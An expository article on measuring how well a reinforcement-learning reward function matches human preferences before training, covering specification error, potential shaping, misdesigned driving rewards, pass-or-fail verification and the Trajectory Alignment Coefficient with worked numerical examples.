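# Measuring how well a reward function matches human preferences before it is used for training

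## Reward functions, specification error and the cost of testing by training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. A reward function sets the reward by giving a number to each step of the program's behaviour or to a whole output. People write this function by hand or fit it to human judgements, and either way it can reward something other than what they want. They usually check it by training a program with it and watching what the program does. This is slow and can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good, so researchers have looked for ways to score a reward function before training.

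### A thermostat that learns

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. At each step it reads the state, which is the room temperature, and takes an action, which is to turn the heater on or off. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as "on whenever the room is below 70". After each action, the room warms or cools according to physics that the agent does not control. The reward function gives 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions.

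The return gives each trajectory a single number, so that the agent can compare them. It is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a room passes through 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the return is 0.9² + 0.9³ = 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. If the heater comes on one step late and the room passes through 65, 64, 66 and 68 degrees, only the last reward is 1, and the return is 0.73. Training changes the policy to raise its expected return.

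The reward function includes nothing else, so this thermostat will not help a household that also wants to keep its heating bill down.

Lambert describes how language models fit the same scheme with a few changes. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the complete reply, and the policy is the language model. There is usually a single reward for the whole reply, with no discounting.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

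Few people could write down a formula for a good reply, but most can say which of two replies they like better. Engineers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, usually a neural network that takes in an output and returns a score. The standard bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers item i to item j:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

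Here r(i) is the score of item i. When the items are trajectories, the score is the return. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the person preferred i, 0 if the person preferred j, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model scores one reply at 2 and another at 1. The formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers the first. If the person did, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose the second reply, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Had the gap been 3 points in the right direction, the loss would have been only 0.05.

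The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices contain a particular kind of noise. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also try assuming that the choices contain no noise, and accept any reward function that orders every labelled pair correctly. Usually many reward functions pass, and they can differ in how they order a new pair. This is one way careful labels can still produce a faulty reward model.

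### Wrong reward or failed training

A specification error is a difference between what a reward function rewards and what the people it serves want. *HumanoidBench*, a collection of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot, comes with a hand-written reference reward for each task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing reward functions, examined 67 policies trained on these tasks. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was to blame, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. These earned about as much without any learning, so the fault lies in the reward. Only two people rated the policies, both of them researchers on the project, but hopping backwards is clearly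 not a natural way to walk. In a simulated care task from the same study, a policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Training can also fail when the reward is correct. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish these failures from faults in the reward model. Reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to its starting point, and a policy trained only on correct rewards can still fail when conditions change. Sparse rewards, such as 1 for finishing a task and 0 for everything else, are a common cause of failure. Such a reward specifies the goal correctly, but an agent that begins by acting at random may never finish the task and so never learn that finishing is rewarded.

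A specification error requires a new reward function, while a training failure requires more computation or another algorithm. Someone who sees a robot lying on the floor cannot tell which is needed. Designers often respond to a training failure by adding rewards for partial progress, and each added reward can introduce a specification error.

### What the usual test costs, and what it misses

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe the usual test of a reward function as the rollout method, which trains a policy on the reward function and then examines runs of that policy, called rollouts. Automated reward design repeats this test many times. In Eureka, one of the best-known systems, a language model writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, the system trains a policy on each, and the language model revises the best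 candidate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of a search for a reward function that trains a robot arm to press a button. All eight candidates passed the check for coding errors, but after a million training steps each, the policy trained on the best candidate succeeded 89% of the time and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. A full search in that study trained 40 policies. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robotics, also identifies full policy training as the reason each evaluation in such systems is resource-intensive.

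The time needed for one training run varies from minutes to weeks. Gleave and colleagues needed about 16 minutes for a point that slides along a line. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Fleig, 2025) reports that testing a single reward function on simulated human bodies with muscles takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. Lambert reports that the developers of the open language model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B extended its final reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. That run rewarded answers that a program could check, so it did not test a reward model, and a test run could be much shorter. It still indicates how much computation optimisation takes for a model of that size.

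Designers also can't adjust a reward function interactively if each change takes a night to evaluate. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving most existing design tools out of a user study. Testing can also be dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues work on insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and highway driving, where trying out a bad policy in the real world could hurt people.

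Testing a reward function by training an agent on it would produce errors even if training took no time or compute. Gleave and colleagues describe false negatives, in which the reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimise it, so a good reward function looks bad. In their example of a false positive, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward function ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, so every rollout looks correct. If something then blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, the worst state, even though B is available. More rollouts in the original environment would not have revealed the error, because an agent that can reach A never has to choose between B and C. Comparing the reward function's ranking of all three states with the user's would have revealed it.

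Casper and colleagues add that the result of such a test may depend on incidental choices, such as the algorithm, the size of the network and the length of training, and that nobody has established which of these matter most. They also point out that researchers use human approval both to train a reward model and to judge the resulting policy. People who overlook a mistake when they compare examples are likely to overlook it again when they watch the rollouts.

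Judging a robot's behavior by watching it is also difficult. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements (0.78), but only weakly for the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid robot (0.26). Contact force and forward speed are hard to judge from video. The benchmark scores also account for some of the disagreement, as the hopping policy's score shows.

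### How experts design rewards

The best evidence on what happens when people rely on training to test reward functions comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). In its survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts design reward functions this way. People counted as experts if they had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a thorough course in it; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

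The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry except on the step right after it eats. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents as they went and had to train at least three. They would win a bonus if their final agent came in the top ten.

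Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward function by computing its best policy with a planning method, which avoids the randomness in training, and checking whether that policy did as well as the best policy for the true goal. 83% of the reward functions passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, and 47% passed when they were in opposite corners. The instructions had asked for a reward that worked in every layout, so 53% of participants had submitted a misspecified reward function, in a world of at most 36 squares. Because the layout changed at random with each training run, someone who happened to see easy layouts could watch an agent succeed and submit a reward function that failed in others, the same false positive as in the A, B, C example.

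The main cause was that participants tended to judge each condition on its own. When asked to think aloud, 83% explained their numbers by ranking the four conditions from best to worst, and only 30% ever mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant who ranked the conditions gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for both. Each number looks sensible, but an agent adds rewards up. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps indefinitely. If it leaves for the food, it risks becoming thirsty on the way and getting −1.0 for every hungry, thirsty step back, so a nine-step walk back cancels the reward from thirty steps of drinking. The best policy under this reward function is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

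The study also found overfitting, in which a reward function works well with one algorithm but fails with others. Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward function each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, since one algorithm out of three suffices. Computer experiments without participants showed the problem more starkly. One reward function earned a score of 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with A2C. Across 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the rankings under different algorithms were at most weakly related, with rank correlations from −0.08 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means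 no relation.

These results come from a single toy world, and the effect may be weaker in other tasks. The correlations are still a problem for anyone who tests reward functions by training on them. If the ranking of candidates depends this much on the algorithm, the rollout method measures the combination of reward function and algorithm, which makes it hard to judge the reward function on its own.

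### Changes that make no difference to the best policy

Two reward functions can look quite different and still ask for the same behaviour. The simplest case is positive rescaling: multiply every reward by 3 and every return triples, so whatever was best remains best. The less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give an agent hints. The designer assigns each state s a value Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

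γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Suppose a robot starts at S and earns a reward of 10 for entering a goal G, where the episode ends. It can go from S through M to G, or detour through N before reaching M. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the potentials be 2 for S, 1 for N, 5 for M and 0 for G.

| Route | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
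|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, G | 0, 10 | 9.0 | 2.5, 5 | 7.0 |
| S, N, M, G | 0, 0, 10 | 8.1 | −1.1, 3.5, 5 | 6.1 |

The individual rewards are now very different, but both returns have fallen by exactly 2, the potential of the starting state. Every other potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The direct route is therefore still better by 0.9. The robot now also gets an early signal, because its first step towards M earns 2.5 immediately.

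Other kinds of hints don't have this guarantee. If the robot gets a bonus of 3 each time it arrives at M, with no charge for leaving, going straight to the goal returns 3 + 9 = 12. Shuttling between M and N forever returns 3 / (1 − 0.81), about 15.8, so the robot earns more by never reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues traced known "bugs" in reward design to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

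In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two trajectories only if both start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. In the robot example, a run that starts at M has an original return of 10, compared with 9 for the direct route from S, but shaping reverses their order by changing the returns to 5 and 7.

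A good score must stay the same under both changes. Otherwise, reward functions with the same best policy would get different scores, and a designer could improve the score without improving anything else. The cross-entropy loss fails this requirement because tripling the scores of 2 and 1 from the earlier comparison lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, although the same reply still scores higher. A score that depends only on the order of the returns is unaffected by rescaling, and also by shaping if the trajectories start in the same state.

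Shaping can determine whether an agent learns quickly, slowly or not at all, and a score that ignores shaping cannot measure this effect. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Researchers can then use a score computed before training to assess the first definition.

Checking a reward function before training requires something to compare it with. The true reward is available in a benchmark but not in most practical work, which is why people design or learn a reward. Muslimani and colleagues instead use a person's ranking of trajectories. They define reward alignment as how well a reward function preserves human preferences, and measure it with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which scores the agreement between the person's ranking and the reward function's from −1 to 1. The trajectories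 must include mediocre and bad behaviour, because if they all end at A, the comparison can't reveal that the reward function ranks B and C in the wrong order. Gleave and colleagues warn that any black-box test of a reward function, including rollouts, is informative only about the situations it visits.

The score must also be much quicker to compute than a policy is to train, which is achievable. A quick version of the measure that Gleave and colleagues propose took 17 seconds to make 25 comparisons between reward functions for the sliding point, while training the policies took more than four hours. A reward function with a better score should also train a better policy, but this is harder to ensure because hard optimisation of a slightly wrong reward can prevent it. Some designers already rely on this connection. CARD, one of the automated systems in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward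 Design*, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and, before training on a new candidate, checks that it ranks the successful ones above the failures.

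## Comparing a reward function's ranking of behaviour with a human's

CARD's check that successes outrank failures is one of a family of pass-or-fail tests. In these tests, someone picks two trajectories, one of which everyone agrees is better, adds up the rewards along each, and checks whether the better one has the higher return. This requires no training and often no simulator, because a person can imagine a short trajectory and add up its rewards by hand.

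### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran this test on published research about self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step, so they relied largely on writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

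This can happen because rewards for progress add up while the penalty for a crash comes only once. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of a car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. One of the seven published reward functions has a less obvious fault. It deducts 50 for a collision and also 50 for running out of time, so a parked car gets the same penalty for not arriving as another car gets for crashing. The parked car also loses a little on every step for being below the target speed.

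Knox and colleagues point out that a reversed pair proves that a reward function is flawed but does not by itself show how serious the flaw is. In this example the flaw is almost certainly serious, because nearly anyone would strongly prefer the parked car. They also describe a way to find such pairs after an agent has done something undesirable. The designer changes the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then computes the return of both versions. If the original earns more, the reward function encourages the behaviour.

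### The crash risk at which driving stops paying

Two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash. But a real policy sometimes arrives and sometimes crashes, so a reward function also has to rank uncertain outcomes correctly. Knox's slides give a return of 10 to a successful trip, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash, which is the order most people would choose. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the parked car's 0, although few people would accept that risk of a crash. Muslimani and colleagues, who use the same numbers, credit the driving task to Knox and MacGlashan's *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024), which describes ways of detecting mismatched orderings and their common causes.

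If the probability of a crash is q, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, so q = 10/60 = 1/6.

The reward function ranks driving above staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. Knox and colleagues call this break-even probability the indifference point, and they convert it into a distance per collision to compare it with human drivers. At a risk of one in six, the car completes five trips for every crash. The crashed trip covers half the distance, so the car travels 5.5 trip lengths per collision. If each trip is 10 km long, the reward function ranks driving above staying parked as long as the car averages more than 55 km per collision.

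By this measure, none of the nine published reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, based on the researchers' rough estimate of that driver's collision rate. A policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would still be acceptable under the strictest one. The other reward function that had passed the parking test is for crossing intersections. It gives 1 for a safe crossing and subtracts 10 for a collision, so the total reward is zero at ten safe crossings per crash, ignoring a small time penalty.

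If a successful 10 km trip earns a reward of 10 and the break-even point is one collision per million kilometres, the penalty for a collision must be about a million. Knox and colleagues consider the objection that an agent facing such a large penalty will stay still, because it drives too badly for moving to be worth the risk, and so will never learn to drive. They answer that the reward function defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A designer can begin training with a smaller penalty, treat the difference as a temporary hint, and raise the penalty to its true value as the agent improves.

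In the slides, Knox also warns about clipping, in which the training software forces every reward into a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a crash penalty of 1,000,000 becomes 1, and one safe arrival worth 1 makes up for the crash. The check should therefore use the rewards the agent receives after clipping.

### A driver's test

A reward function can pass several such checks and still fail the next one. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) studied when a short list of questions can prove that an agent is aligned. They call an agent exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function, and aligned to within ε if, from every state, its policy's return under that function is at most ε below the best policy's.

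An agent that perfectly maximises its own reward function is exactly aligned with a person when every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward function is also optimal under the person's. Sharing one optimal policy is not enough, because a reward function that gives 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including both the best and the worst under the person's reward function.

The proof that a few comparisons can suffice assumes that the agent maximises reward perfectly, and that its reward function and the person's are weighted sums of the same features, such as distance covered and number of collisions. Suppose a reward function adds 1 per kilometre and subtracts c per collision. To rank a parked car above a 10 km trip that ends in a crash halfway, it needs 5 − c < 0, so c must exceed 5. To rank the parked car above a trip with a 10% risk of such a crash, it needs 9.5 − 0.1c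 < 0, so c must exceed 95. Any c that passes the second comparison also passes the first, so the first is redundant. With more features, each comparison divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out one side. A test is complete if its comparisons leave only weights whose best policies are the right ones.

Such a list can be short. In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, the person's reward function gives 50 for a green goal cell, −1 for a white cell and −50 for a blue water cell. Two comparisons are enough to verify any agent that meets the assumptions. One checks that the agent prefers going to the goal over crossing more white cells, and the other that it prefers crossing white cells over blue ones.

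Most people can't write their values down as weights, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from answers to comparisons in a driving simulator. With a simulated person, one test classified every candidate correctly using only six of the 100 comparisons collected. In a pilot study with real people's answers, the resulting test was 72% accurate. This falls far short of proof and suggests that the guarantees depend heavily on having answers with little noise and the right features.

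Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use the same geometry to build a reward function instead of testing one. They call a reward function human-aligned if it preserves a given preference ordering over trajectories. They start with all possible weights, then repeatedly construct two trajectories whose comparison would cut the remaining region about in half and ask a person which is better. The number of questions grows roughly linearly with the number of reward terms and logarithmically with the required precision. Because they ask only questions that earlier answers leave open, the answers can't contradict each other. A mistaken answer can therefore permanently rule out the right weights without any later contradiction to reveal the error.

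Muslimani and colleagues raise two objections to pass-or-fail verification. First, it gives the same result for a reward function with one small fault as for one that gets almost everything backwards, so it does little to help a designer tell whether the latest change was an improvement. Second, a definition based on optimal policies leaves out how a reward function ranks mediocre behaviour, although an agent that learns while it works may behave that way much of the time.

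### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient gives a number from −1 to 1 instead of a verdict. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed it to measure how common and how severe misalignment is in human-designed reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues later worked out its properties.

A person first judges which trajectory in each pair is better, or whether they are equally good. The person can skip some pairs, but the answers must be transitive, so someone who ranks A above B and B above C must not rank C above A. The designer then computes each trajectory's return under the candidate reward function and ranks the same pairs by return. An item in a pair can also be a gamble over several trajectories, which is ranked by its expected return. The designer uses both rankings to sort the pairs into four groups and counts the pairs in each.

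| Count | Person's judgement | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| P (concordant) | one is better | the same one is higher |
| Q (discordant) | one is better | the other one is higher |
| X0 | one is better | equal |
| Y0 | equally good | one is higher |

A pair that is tied on both sides enters none of the counts. The score is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X0)(P + Q + Y0))

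The numerator is the number of agreements minus the number of reversals. The denominator is the geometric mean of P + Q + X0, the number of pairs in which the person has a preference, and P + Q + Y0, the number in which the returns differ. The score therefore reaches 1 only if the reward function reproduces every preference and every tie.

In the driving example, a cautious person would rank the successful trip (return 10) first, then the parked car (0), then the gamble with a 10% crash risk (4), then the certain crash (−50).

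| Pair | Person prefers | Returns | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| success, parked | success | 10, 0 | P |
| success, gamble | success | 10, 4 | P |
| success, crash | success | 10, −50 | P |
| parked, gamble | parked | 0, 4 | Q |
| parked, crash | parked | 0, −50 | P |
| gamble, crash | gamble | 4, −50 | P |

Five pairs agree, one is reversed and none is tied, so the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

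Suppose there are ties, with P = 6, Q = 2, X0 = 1 and Y0 = 1. The score is 4 / √(9 × 9) = 0.44. Leaving out the two tied pairs would raise it to 4/8 = 0.5.

The score assesses the discount factor along with the reward function, because both affect the returns. If one trajectory earns 3 immediately and another earns 10 after fifteen steps, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the later reward worth 8.6, so the second trajectory ranks higher. A discount factor of 0.9 makes that reward worth only 2.1, which reverses the ranking and can give the same reward function a different score.

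### The link to pairwise accuracy

People who test reward models for language models usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the human's choice higher. Without ties, the two measures contain the same information. If there are N pairs, then P + Q = N, and the coefficient reduces to (P − Q)/N, the form that appears in a proof in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Write a for the accuracy, P/N. Then Q/N = 1 − a, and

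TAC = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1.

The driving reward has an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, and a score of 0.67. An accuracy of 50%, the average result of flipping a coin, corresponds to a score of 0, and an accuracy of 90% corresponds to a score of 0.8. The two measures give the same ranking of candidate reward functions and differ only in scale.

When a reward function produces ties, a higher score may not mean higher accuracy. Suppose a person states a clear preference in ten pairs. One reward function gets eight right and reverses two, for a score of 0.6. Another gets five right and gives equal returns in the other five, so its score is 5 / √(10 × 5) = 0.71. The second scores higher even though it doesn't rank half of the pairs. Counting a tie as half right would reverse the order, with accuracies of 80% and 75%. A designer who compares a sparse reward function with a detailed one should therefore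 look at the four counts as well as the final score. If a reward function gives every trajectory the same return, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

### Why potential shaping leaves the score unchanged

Positive rescaling can't change the order of two returns, so the score ignores it.

For shaping, let G be the original return of a trajectory that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step changes the return after T steps to

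G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in between cancel, as they did in the previous section's robot example. If the trajectory runs without end and the potentials are bounded, γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, because γ is less than 1. That leaves

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

For a gamble, or for a policy whose starting state varies, averaging gives E[G′] = E[G] − E[Φ(s₀)]. If two items have the same distribution of starting states, shaping subtracts the same constant from both, so their order or tie doesn't change. If this is true of every pair the person compared, then P, Q, X0 and Y0 stay the same, and so does the score.

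### Different starts and short clips

The robot example also showed that shaping can reverse the ranking of two trajectories that start in different states. Muslimani and colleagues construct a potential that does this for any such pair. If one trajectory's return is higher by D, the potential is slightly larger than D at that trajectory's starting state and zero everywhere else, which more than cancels the difference.

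Each reversal of this kind moves a pair from P to Q. With ten pairs and no ties, one reversal lowers the score by 0.2, even though the best policy has not changed. For this reason, Muslimani and colleagues fixed the agent's starting cell and the positions of the food and water when they generated trajectories for their own study.

Trajectories that stop early cause a different problem, because the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is no longer zero. Suppose two one-step clips of the same robot both start at S. In one the robot moves to M, next to the goal, and in the other it moves to N, on a detour. Neither clip reaches the goal, so both have an original return of 0. With the potentials used before (2 for S, 5 for M and 1 for N), the shaped returns are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. If the person prefers the move to M, shaping raises the score by replacing a tie with a ranking that matches the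 person's preference.

The shaped ranking is arguably better here, so the difficulty is in using the return to judge a short clip. A person who watches the robot step towards M can see that it is about to reach the goal, but the clip's return leaves out everything after the last frame. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox et al. (2024) found that a model based on how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones predicted real people's preferences better than the usual model based on summed reward.

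Shaping can reproduce this kind of judgement if the potential of each state is the best return that the robot can obtain from there, which is 9 for S, 10 for M and 9 for N. The clip that moves to M then has a shaped return of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, because that move is not a mistake. The clip that moves to N has a shaped return of 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, because the detour reduces the best obtainable return by 0.9. But computing these potentials requires knowing the best policy, which designers hoped to avoid finding.

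Short clips particularly lower the scores of sparse rewards. Suppose a person states ten clear preferences between pairs of clips, and only one clip in all the pairs reaches the goal. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal ranks that pair as the person does and ties the other nine, so it scores 1 / √(10 × 1) = 0.32. This low score is weak evidence of a flaw in the reward function, which may specify the task perfectly.

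How much of the final state's potential remains in the return depends on the length of the trajectory. Muslimani and colleagues use episodes of 200 steps in the grid world Hungry Thirsty. With a discount factor of 0.99, shaping would leave about 13% of that potential (0.99²⁰⁰) in the return, compared with about 90% after ten steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) studies shaping in tasks that end. In such tasks, setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can finish, as the robot example does at its goal, makes the leftover term zero for trajectories of any length.

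Unequal lengths can distort the ranking even without shaping. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), who introduced CARD in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, noticed that a robot's successful attempts are usually shorter than its failures because the episode stops once the task is done. A long failure can then collect more reward than a short success, so CARD divides each return by the number of steps. The strict version of the check requires the worst success to have a higher average than the best failure. In practice, CARD accepts a reward function if the share of successes that outscore failures exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it skips training and has the language model revise the function.

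Dividing the return by episode length can hide a fault, because an agent maximises the total, not the average. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 for each step that its hand is near a door handle and 1 for the step that opens the door. Without discounting, a success after 20 steps earns 19 × 0.5 + 1 = 10.5, an average of 0.525 per step. A robot that hovers by the handle for 100 steps earns 50, an average of 0.5. Comparing averages would miss the fault, but comparing totals would show that the robot earns more by never opening the door.

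### What counting pairs leaves out

The coefficient uses only the order of the returns, so rescaling them does not change it. However, it also gives every pair the same weight, whether the choice is between two good landings or between a landing and a crash.

Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B, C, from best to worst. A reward function that ranks them B, A, C and one that ranks them A, C, B each agree with the person on two pairs and reverse one, so both score (2 − 1)/3, or one third. But if all three outcomes are available, only an agent trained on the second reward function chooses A, the outcome the person prefers.

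A mistake lower in the ranking can do more damage than a mistake at the top. Suppose A is worth 10 to the person, B 9 and C −100, and that one reward function ranks them B, A, C while another ranks them A, C, B. When all three are available, an agent following the first ranking chooses B and loses 1, while an agent following the second chooses A and loses nothing. When A is blocked, the first agent still chooses B and loses nothing, but the second chooses C and loses 109. If A is blocked more than once in 110 times, the first reward function does less damage on average, even though its top choice is wrong. The score isn't enough to choose between the two reward functions, because the better choice depends on how much the outcomes matter and how often each is available.

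The score is also insensitive to the size of a penalty. In the driving example, the gamble has an expected return of 9 − 0.1c, where c is the penalty for a crash. The score is 0.67 whether c is 1, 50 or 89. At 91, the gamble's expected return falls just below the parked car's, and the score rises to a perfect 1. A designer who raised the penalty from 1 to 89 would make the reward function much safer but see no change in the score.

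Even the perfect score is misleading. With a penalty of 91, driving and staying parked score equally at a crash risk of 10/101, or about 9.9%, so the reward function still ranks driving above staying parked for a car that crashes on 9% of its trips. The four items could not reveal this because their only gamble had a 10% crash risk. If the designer had left out gambles, any penalty above zero would have put success, parking and crashing in the right order. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general, since several reward functions can often fit the same data equally well even when the data are unlimited. It also identifies which differences between reward functions comparisons of trajectories cannot settle. Whether those differences matter depends on what the reward function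 is for.

A better choice of comparisons can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the designer adds a gamble with a 1% crash risk and the person still prefers to stay parked. With a penalty of 91, the gamble has an expected return of 9.0, compared with 0 for staying parked. The reward function now ranks one pair in ten in the opposite order to the person, so its score drops from 1 to 0.8. Restoring the score to 1 would require a penalty of more than 990.

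## Which behaviour people compare, and how far their comparisons can be trusted

A score computed from human comparisons can only be as good as the comparisons. The trajectories may leave out the behaviour that would expose a fault. In the last section's driving example, a faulty crash penalty got a perfect score because nobody had included a gamble with a 1% crash risk. There may also be too few trajectories, and people's answers may contradict each other or mean something other than what the formula assumes.

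### Trajectories that differ in kind

If all the trajectories visit the same few states, the score may miss faults in how the reward function treats other states. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise collecting qualitatively different behaviour. It can come from agents partly trained on different reward functions, from human demonstrations, or from programs that have learned to imitate people.

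For their own study in Hungry Thirsty, they stopped training agents early and sorted recordings of them into low (1 to 29), medium (30 to 59) and high (60 or more) bands by the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. They drew four recordings at random from each band. Under the best policy, the agent is not hungry on an average of about 96 steps in a 200-step episode.

The bands guarantee a spread in quality but not in the kinds of mistake. According to the paper's appendix, these agents trained on the task's own measure of success, so they probably failed mostly because they had not finished learning. An agent trained on a faulty reward function may instead stay at the water because that earns the most. If no recording shows an agent doing this, the comparisons can't reveal that a candidate reward function favours it. Agents trained on several reward functions, some of them faulty,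 are therefore the better source of recordings. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* uses such agents for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

A useful set of comparisons needs some pairs of behaviours that differ greatly and some that differ only slightly. People can easily judge large differences, but most reward functions will also rank those pairs correctly, so they do little to separate good candidates. Pairs with small differences separate candidates better, but people make more mistakes on them.

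Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, get their trajectories as a by-product of searching for a reward function. In each round, their system trains one racing agent on each of several reward functions, and a vision-language model, which takes in video and text, compares every pair of agents. In later rounds, the system uses these comparisons to discard poorly aligned reward functions before training on them. The data therefore include the mistakes that earlier reward functions caused. But the first round starts without any comparisons, so the system can't discard reward functions this way until one round of training has finished.

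### Learned rewards that fail a new agent

Narrow data can make a reward model inaccurate even when the agent trained alongside it performs well. In a common form of reward learning, a labeller compares clips of an agent's behaviour, the reward model learns from the answers, the agent trains on the updated model, and the cycle repeats. Researchers usually judged the result by how well this agent performed. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If the reward model describes the task, the new agent should do about as well as the original.

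In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the researchers varied how long they trained the original agent, up to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, and five new agents on each model. Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent produces clips almost entirely of good running. The reward model is therefore trained on few comparisons between poor and mediocre behaviour, which is where a new agent starts. This explanation remains a hypothesis, and the effect of longer training did not appear clearly in their grid worlds.

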